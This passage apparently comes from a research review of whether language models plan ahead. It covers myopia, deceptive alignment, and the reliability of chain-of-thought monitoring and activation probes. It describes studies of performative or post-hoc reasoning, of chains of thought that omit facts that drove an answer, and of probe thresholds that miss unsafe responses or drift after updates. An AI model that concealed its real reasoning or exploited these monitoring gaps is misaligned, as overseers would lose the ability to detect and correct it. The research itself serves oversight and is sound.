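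Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) are more positive in *What's the plan?*, where they call implicit planning universal in models with at least one billion parameters. They steered 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters toward a different rhyme by adding a vector at a single token near the end of a couplet's first line. Most of the models then used the new rhyme about as often as they normally rhyme. Gemma 2 9B, for example, ended a line with "where true joy will sing" before steering and "bathed in a golden light" after it.

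The steering result alone doesn't establish that the model plans the rhyme. Steering worked most consistently at the last word of the first line, and Ma and Rui found that nearly all models take the rhyme directly from that word. Steering there may change which sound the model looks up near the end of the second line, without any planning before then.

Maar and colleagues also ran a test without steering, in which they removed the first line and the final word of the second, then had each model complete the second line. In every model, the completions had the original rhyme more often than chance, so the earlier words in the line do help predict its rhyme. Part of this effect may come from the subject, since a line that follows one about the night may well end in "light" even if the model ignores sound. Comparing these lines with unrhymed lines on the same subject would show how much of the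 effect the subject explains.

### Training on whole responses

Ordinary training may also discourage planning because it uses teacher forcing, in which the model always receives the true earlier tokens instead of its own predictions. If it wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant", the training text still supplies "an", so the mistake doesn't affect the next prediction.

In *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024), Gregor Bachmann and Vaishnavh Nagarajan argue that training a model to predict one token at a time lets it learn shortcuts. For example, an author might decide how a story will end and then invent a conflict that leads there. A model trained on the finished story can learn to predict the ending from the conflict, which is easier than learning to choose an ending first. They conjecture that the model would then write stories with arbitrary conflicts and contrived endings.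 However, models that Ustaomeroglu and colleagues trained with ordinary next-token prediction still encoded later steps of a route when the task required it, so this kind of training doesn't rule out preparation altogether.

Reinforcement learning removes this protection. The model writes its own response and receives a reward $R$ for the whole of it. In the simplest version, training follows

$$\mathbb{E}\left[R \sum_t \nabla \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t})\right]$$

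where $y_t$ is the $t$-th token of the response, $y_{<t}$ is the prompt and everything written before that token, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over responses. The same reward multiplies every term, so a high reward makes all the response's tokens more likely, including the first. If letters that open by dating the boiler's failure tend to end with a more convincing deadline, the opening gets credit for the ending. Next-token training can shape what a model stores for later use, but it gives no such credit to the choice of an early token.

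*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) trains a small transformer to determine whether a string of 50 bits contains an odd number of ones. Next-token training followed by reinforcement learning, with a reward only for the correct final token, beat next-token training alone. Responses also got longer during reinforcement learning. A reward for the last token can therefore change the length of the text before it, although the experiment doesn't show whether the model represents that length in advance.

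There is little evidence that reinforcement learning produces more internal planning. Hanna and Ameisen only suggest that it might, and in their tests instruction-tuned models did better than base models at choosing between "is" and "are" but not between "a" and "an". The 7B model that Xu and colleagues trained with reinforcement learning still had a short horizon in its reasoning.

Better probe scores after such training wouldn't prove that the model plans more, either. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) shows in theory that policy-gradient training, the family of methods that the formula describes, steadily makes a model's outputs less diverse, even after the model gets every training problem right. If a model gives nearly the same response each time, the response's length and content are easier to predict from the prompt, even if the model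 plans no more than before.

### Myopia in AI safety

Safety researchers became interested in myopia as a possible protection against deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training so that it can pursue other aims later. An agent that gave no weight to the future would have no obvious reason to do this. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* separates three properties that people call myopia:

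- **Cognitive myopia** means computing nothing about the future. Next-token training doesn't produce this, since predicting a chess move well can require working out the opponent's replies.
- **Value myopia** means optimising only the next prediction. Transformers don't have this property either, because training rewards accuracy over the whole text. Wu and colleagues' 0.02 is an estimate of how much GPT-2 sacrifices, and it is small.
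- **Consequence-blindness** means choosing outputs without regard to their effects. Next-token training does encourage this, because the training text is already fixed and no prediction can change what comes next.

In a comment on the post, Caspar Oesterheld illustrates the last two with a model that builds one internal summary of its input and uses it to predict two things in turn. Training shapes the summary to help with both predictions, so if the summary's capacity is limited, the model may lose some accuracy on the first to gain some on the second. But the model makes the second prediction from the true first value, not from its own first prediction, so training never rewards a first prediction for making the second easier.

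Teacher forcing thus weakens the pressure to plan and keeps a model from learning to choose tokens based on their consequences.

A decoded length or answer is evidence only about cognitive myopia. If a probe predicts from the pre-generation state that a letter to a landlord will be 240 tokens long, the model has at most computed something about later text. That doesn't mean it prefers that length, just as a weather forecaster can predict rain without preferring it. Even a plan that shapes the text, such as writing "an" because "accountant" will follow, would be expected from a consequence-blind model that imitates people, since people write "an accountant". To show that a model chooses tokens for their effects, we would need a case where it gives up a more probable or better-rewarded output now to bring about something later.

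Reinforcement learning changes this too. Another comment on the post, written after OpenAI released its reasoning model o1, points out that such a model is no longer consequence-blind, because its training rewards tokens for what they lead to later in the chain of thought. This is true within one response, but the reward usually doesn't depend on what happens afterwards. In that case, training gives the model no direct reason to favour outcomes after the response ends, and worries about deceptive alignment start with models that do favour them.

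A short-sighted training objective still doesn't guarantee a short-sighted model. *Testing for consequence blindness in LLMs using the HI ADS*, a forum post that proposes testing models directly for consequence blindness, cites a result from Q-learning. This form of reinforcement learning estimates the value of each action, and some versions may produce systems that are not consequence-blind even when set to count only immediate rewards. Testing a pretrained language model is harder, because the model may fail the test simply by imitating people who act with later benefits in mind.

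## What do early plans mean for trusting written reasoning?

Leading AI companies already use language models to read another model's chain of thought and flag signs of misbehaviour, a practice called chain-of-thought monitoring. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, supports this practice, arguing that reasoning in human language offers a unique opportunity for AI safety. That case is weaker when a model settles on an answer before writing, because some of the text may then be post-hoc reasoning. Post-hoc reasoning seems to be common on questions that a model finds easy, and much rarer on questions that it can't answer without writing.

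### Reading the answer before the text reveals it

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) measured how much sooner a model's answer can be read from its hidden states than from its text. They studied two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS-120B, on four-option multiple-choice questions. The questions came from MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU that mainly requires recall, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 science questions that usually take several steps of reasoning.

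At many points in each chain of thought, they predicted the model's final answer in three ways:

- **Attention probe.** The probe gives each token's hidden state a learned weight, combines the weighted states and predicts one of the four options. The researchers trained it on reasoning cut off at random points so that it would work at any stage.
- **Forced answer.** They cut the reasoning off and made the model answer immediately.
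- **Text monitor.** Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash read the reasoning so far and named the option that the model seemed to favour, or answered "N/A" if the text didn't point to one.

Averaged over all points in R1's reasoning on MMLU, a linear probe on a single token was right only 32% of the time, compared with 88% for the attention probe, so the answer doesn't seem to be readable at every token. An attention probe trained on random labels was right 28% of the time, but this control is weak because such a probe can only memorise.

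On MMLU, the attention probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start of the reasoning, while the text monitor lagged behind. On GPQA, all three started much lower and improved at similar rates. Boppana and colleagues summarised this by comparing how steeply each method's accuracy rose over the reasoning. In the table, a value near 0 means the text revealed the answer about as fast as the other method found it.

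| Model and questions | Probe compared with monitor | Forced answer compared with monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, GPQA | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The researchers call reasoning "performative" when the model keeps deliberating in writing without revealing that it already strongly favours an answer. *Reasoning Theater*, a web summary by Goodfire, the interpretability company where most of them work, adds that the word doesn't imply deception. Training rewards reasoning that leads to correct answers, so the text only has to be useful to the model.

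One question was about what people meant by the term "New World Order". The probe gave one option a probability above 90% from the start, but R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. On a question about the programming language Python 3, the probe first gave the highest probability to the answer that would be right for Python 2. It switched at the 38th step, when R1 noted the difference between the versions.

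The size of the gap on MMLU depends partly on the monitor's instructions. Gemini was instructed not to solve the question itself and to prefer "N/A" to an early guess. The comparison therefore measures what the reasoning has disclosed, and an overseer may be able to predict much more. Gemini can probably answer many of these questions, and its answers would often match R1's. Boppana and colleagues don't report how well Gemini's own answers would predict R1's.

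Smaller models had a smaller gap between the probe and the text on the same questions. In the versions of R1 distilled into Qwen models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, the text revealed more of what the probe could read, particularly in the first half of the reasoning. Boppana and colleagues suggest that these questions are harder for smaller models, which need the written steps to reach an answer.

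Changes of course in the text, such as "Wait" or a sudden realisation, are some evidence of doubt. The probe's confidence stayed at or above 90% throughout 215 of R1's 522 MMLU responses. Those responses contained 0.020 changes of course per step, compared with 0.045 in the others. Within a single response, however, the changes didn't reliably coincide with shifts in the probe's prediction.

### Stopping when the probe is confident

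If the rest of the reasoning is redundant, a probe could stop it. Boppana and colleagues ended each chain of thought when the attention probe reached 95% confidence and took the probe's prediction as the answer. Goodfire gives these results:

| Model and questions | Tokens saved | Accuracy, as a share of full reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 67.7% | 96.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA | 33.4% | 100.8% |
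| GPT-OSS-120B, MMLU | 61.3% | 94.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, GPQA | 26.1% | 98.2% |

With an 80% threshold, R1 used half as many tokens on GPQA and kept 97% of its accuracy. The probe was trained only on MMLU, so this result shows that its signal carries over to harder questions. But the GPQA test set has only 157 questions, so a difference of one or two points means little.

### When the answer stops changing

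Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for the sentence at which a model settles on its answer. They cut the reasoning off after each sentence, made the model answer, and recorded its confidence $p_i$ in whatever answer it gave after sentence $i$. The commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest jump in confidence:

$$i^* = \arg\max_i \,(p_i - p_{i-1})$$

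In GPT-OSS-20B, the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the next largest, so the answer tends to emerge suddenly. The boundary's position depended mostly on the model. Gemma-4-26B often reached it after 13% to 23% of its reasoning, and GPT-OSS-20B after 43% to 68%.

To test whether the later text matters, the researchers altered numbers in GPT-OSS's solutions to AIME 2025 problems. When they altered 20% of the numbers after the boundary, the answer stayed the same 95% of the time, compared with 61% for numbers up to the boundary. When they altered half the numbers, the answer stayed the same 72% and 27% of the time, respectively. The later text clearly matters less, but a 28% chance of changing the answer is hard to reconcile with their description of it as having "little to no impact". The test also made it easier for the model to keep its answer when the later numbers were wrong, because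 it still had the intact early reasoning. When the early numbers were wrong, it had no later reasoning with which to correct them.

Scalena and colleagues kept only problems that the model couldn't solve without reasoning. Before the boundary, the model often gave a different answer with high confidence and then revised it, so this part of the reasoning helped determine the final answer. An overseer can't easily see where this part ends, because models keep hedging and rechecking their answers after the boundary.

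This selection may also explain why Boppana and colleagues found that performative reasoning depends on difficulty, whereas Scalena and colleagues found that the model matters more. Scalena and colleagues had already removed the problems that a model can answer immediately, which are probably the ones behind the large gap on MMLU.

Models often don't change their answers on easier questions. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) forced Qwen3-4B to answer after every sentence of its reasoning and found that its answer changed in only 32% of queries. After the last change, the model wrote another 760 tokens on average. Its choice of tool almost never changed, which fits Esakkiraja and colleagues' finding that they could read tool decisions before the thinking started.

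*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) concludes instead that models settle on their answers near the end of their written reasoning. It defines commitment as the point from which a model answers correctly every time it is interrupted and made to answer. On the paper's step-by-step calculations, models could often answer correctly straight from the prompt, but then gave wrong answers when interrupted partway through.

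The definitions account for some of this difference. A single wrong forced answer late in the reasoning moves the strict commitment point later. Datta and colleagues treat brief flips as noise and counted about three per chain of thought on multiple-choice and numerical questions. Forcing an answer mid-calculation may also cause errors the model wouldn't otherwise make. Scalena and colleagues acknowledge that their boundary shows only what the model would answer if forced to stop.

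Some early commitment is also simply a result of the response format. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) finds that models usually favour their eventual answer before they write it, partly because a required format makes them write other lines first.

### Steps that do not affect the answer

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, scored every step of a chain of thought by its effect on the final answer. They made small random changes to the numbers in a step and measured how much the model's confidence in its original answer changed. They did this with the earlier steps intact, which tests whether the answer needs the step, and again with the earlier numbers altered too, which tests whether the step can produce the answer by itself. The score averages the size of the two effects:

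$$\text{score} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\,|\Delta_{\text{intact}}| + |\Delta_{\text{altered}}|\,\right)$$

Each $\Delta$ is the model's confidence with the original step minus its confidence with the changed one. Zhao and colleagues call a step "decorative" if its score is at most 0.005, meaning that changing it shifts the confidence by half a percentage point or less on average. On MATH, nearly 60% of steps from Qwen3.6-35B were decorative, compared with about 35% from Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% from Nemotron3-Super-120B. Larger models generally had fewer decorative steps. These steps were mixed in with the ones that mattered, and some of them were checks of earlier work.

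A low score doesn't always mean that the model ignored a step. If two steps contain the same intermediate result, changing only one of them may have no effect because the model can use the other. This redundancy doesn't mislead readers, since both steps describe a calculation that the model uses. The method also changes only numbers, so it suits mathematics better than arguments in words.

The scores identify text that the model can do without. Removing the lowest-scoring half of the steps from Nemotron3-Super-120B's reasoning preserved most of its accuracy on MATH, while removing the highest-scoring steps quickly reduced it. The researchers then fine-tuned a smaller Nemotron model on 300 shortened chains. Its average reasoning on MATH fell by a third, from 732 to 488 tokens, with no loss of accuracy. The researchers describe this as a 66% reduction, but 488 tokens is about 67% of the original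 length.

Zhao and colleagues also changed whether a model used a step. They took the average difference between the hidden states of high-scoring and low-scoring steps and added it to a step containing an error. In a Qwen2.5 model on AMC problems, this made 55% of previously correct answers wrong, compared with 4% when they added a random direction. The model's hidden states therefore reflect whether it is using a step, and a probe might be able to detect this.

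### Justification or working?

These results may mean that much written reasoning is post-hoc. Cox and colleagues' finding that models steered towards a wrong answer often invented premises to fit it supports this interpretation. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) adds evidence that the early signal affects the outcome. Removing the direction of the answer token from the hidden states changed whether the answer was correct in up to 23% of a Qwen model's MATH problems, and in up to 55% of cases for a larger distilled model on a logic task. Typical effects are smaller. The paper also reports that, across nine models and seven benchmarks, internal commitment to an answer and the answer's arrival in the text matched on only 61.9% of steps.

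The opposing view is that this problem mostly affects tasks the model could have answered without writing. Scott Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025 that monitoring becomes reliable when a model needs its chain of thought. The model clearly needed it in Xu and colleagues' Parity experiment, because no answer was readable until the model had nearly finished counting.

In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) tested how a model's reliance on its written reasoning changes with task difficulty. They inserted an error into one step of a correct chain of thought, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. Gemma-2-9B followed the error to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K, where its normal accuracy was 87%. The share rose to 22.3% on MMLU, where its accuracy was 75%, and to 40.9% on a set of hard reasoning tasks, where it was 58%. The errors differed between datasets,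 so they also compared errors of the same kind. Altered numbers misled the model in 64.5% of cases on hard multi-step arithmetic.

If a model follows an error in its written reasoning, the text affects its answer, but the model may also be unable to recognise the error. A weak student would copy a wrong step too, whether or not the written steps were necessary. Jia and Mu see a problem for monitoring on both easy tasks, where the text carries little signal, and hard tasks, where a mistake can spread before a monitor intervenes. But for an overseer who wants to understand the answer, the hard tasks are much better, because the text does shape the result.

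A chain of thought can be necessary and still leave out something important. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, gave four models from the Qwen-3 and Gemma-4 families difficult classification problems, including medical diagnoses. They kept cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the right answer without reasoning. They then compared how often it was right with and without one fact about the patient. If $p_1$ and $p_0$ are these two rates, the fact must have influenced at least this share of the correct responses:

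$$\frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1}$$

For example, if the model is right 50% of the time with the fact and 40% without it, the fact influenced at least a fifth of its correct diagnoses. On the medical task, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of correct diagnoses, and one clinical attribute influenced at least 24%. The reasoning almost never mentioned either influence.

Post-hoc reasoning can't explain these omissions, because the model had no answer to justify before it started. Bürger and colleagues suggest that a model may need many written steps for one part of a problem but use another fact in a single pass through the network. In the landlord letter, a model might need written steps to calculate a refund, while the tenant's name affects how firmly it words the demand. The reasoning could be accurate about the refund and never mention the name. Bürger and colleagues expect monitoring to work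 best when the model must spend many consecutive steps on the thing the overseer wants to detect.

The opposing view is only partly reassuring, because misbehaviour isn't necessarily most dangerous on difficult tasks. Deciding whether to comply with a harmful request, for instance, may require very little reasoning.

### Predicting an unsafe response

Chan, Yong and Bach (2025), in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, studied that decision directly. They gave harmful requests to five open reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The models had received safety training, then further training on mathematical and scientific reasoning, which tends to weaken the effects of safety training. The researchers cut off each chain of thought after every sentence, had the model respond, and used an automatic judge to label each response safe (a refusal) or unsafe.

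They compressed the last layer's hidden state at the end of each sentence to 50 numbers and trained a linear probe on the result. They compared the probe with several text-based methods, including the small OpenAI model GPT-4.1-nano and classifiers trained to recognise harmful content. The table gives F1 scores for identifying safe responses on StrongReject, a set of 313 harmful prompts. The F1 score is high, up to a maximum of 100, when a method finds most of the safe responses and labels few unsafe ones as safe.

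| Model | Guessing | Best text method | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-7B | 27.0 | 52.1 | 69.1 |
| s1.1-14B | 14.0 | 46.8 | 54.8 |
| s1.1-32B | 44.8 | 66.6 | 75.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 22.7 | 44.0 | 56.3 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 25.9 | 52.4 | 58.0 |

The text methods failed partly because harmful or cautious reasoning didn't reliably lead to a matching response. In one case, a model noted that the request was illegal and then complied. Seven graduate students also did worse than the probe on a sample of 60 cases. But when precision was averaged over all possible thresholds, the best text classifier matched the probe on the distilled Qwen model and beat it on the Llama one.

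The probe could also predict the outcome early, with an F1 score of about 50 before any reasoning in two versions of the 7B model. The score rose steadily to between 75 and 80 by the end. Chan and colleagues don't compare the early score with that of a predictor that uses only the request's wording. At the end of a sentence, the probe may also detect words that the model is about to write, the confound documented in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*. Chan and colleagues note that they tested only refusals and that the signal may correlate with the decision without causing it.

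### How reliable would a probe have to be?

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, points out that a model's hidden states are computed from the text it has received and written. In principle, an observer with all of that text and unlimited computing power could predict as well as any probe. In practice, a probe has an advantage because it reuses computation the model has already done and can learn from few examples. Chan and colleagues' probe was effective with as few as 50.

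A probe can be good at ranking the cases it is meant to detect above others and still miss many of them once an overseer sets a threshold for raising an alarm. Gao combined hidden states with visible text to detect high-stakes requests and got an AUROC of 0.957, but the monitor caught only 64% of those requests when its threshold allowed 5% false alarms. In a test of agents exposed to malicious instructions, a probe with an AUROC of 0.922 caught none of the 38 unsafe cases at the same false alarm rate.

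Even a 5% false-alarm rate is too high if unsafe responses are rare. Suppose that one response in 1,000 is unsafe and that a probe catches 64% of the unsafe ones. Among 100,000 responses, it would flag 64 unsafe ones and 4,995 safe ones, so about one alarm in 80 would be real. If the false-alarm rate were 0.1% and the probe still caught 64%, about two alarms in five would be real.

Checking a response repeatedly as the model writes it makes the problem worse. If each check has a false-alarm rate $p$ and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in $n$ checks is

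$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 20 checks is 64%. The real figure should be lower, because consecutive checks of one response are probably not independent, but the overseer still needs to set the threshold for whole responses instead of single sentences.

Setting a strict threshold also takes many safe examples. If the overseer sets it at the highest score among $m$ independent safe examples, then $(1-\alpha)^m$ must be at most 0.05 to be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is no higher than $\alpha$. That requires 59 examples for a 5% rate and 2,995 for a 0.1% rate. New requests must also resemble those examples. In one of Gao's tests, thresholds intended to give 10% false alarms gave 19% to 20%.

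A probe's threshold can stop working after a model update even if the probe still ranks cases well. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) finds that harmless updates shift the false-alarm rate while AUROC hardly changes. It recommends re-estimating that rate on trusted, harmless prompts, which detects most damaging updates. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that Google's probes for detecting cyber misuse work well alongside classifiers that read text, but that both still struggle with unfamiliar kinds of input.

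Combining probes with written reasoning makes sense because they provide different information. The written reasons may not be the real ones, but a probe's score gives no reasons that a person could check. If a probe strongly predicts an answer while the text still presents the options as open, an overseer shouldn't take the written hesitation as evidence of doubt.
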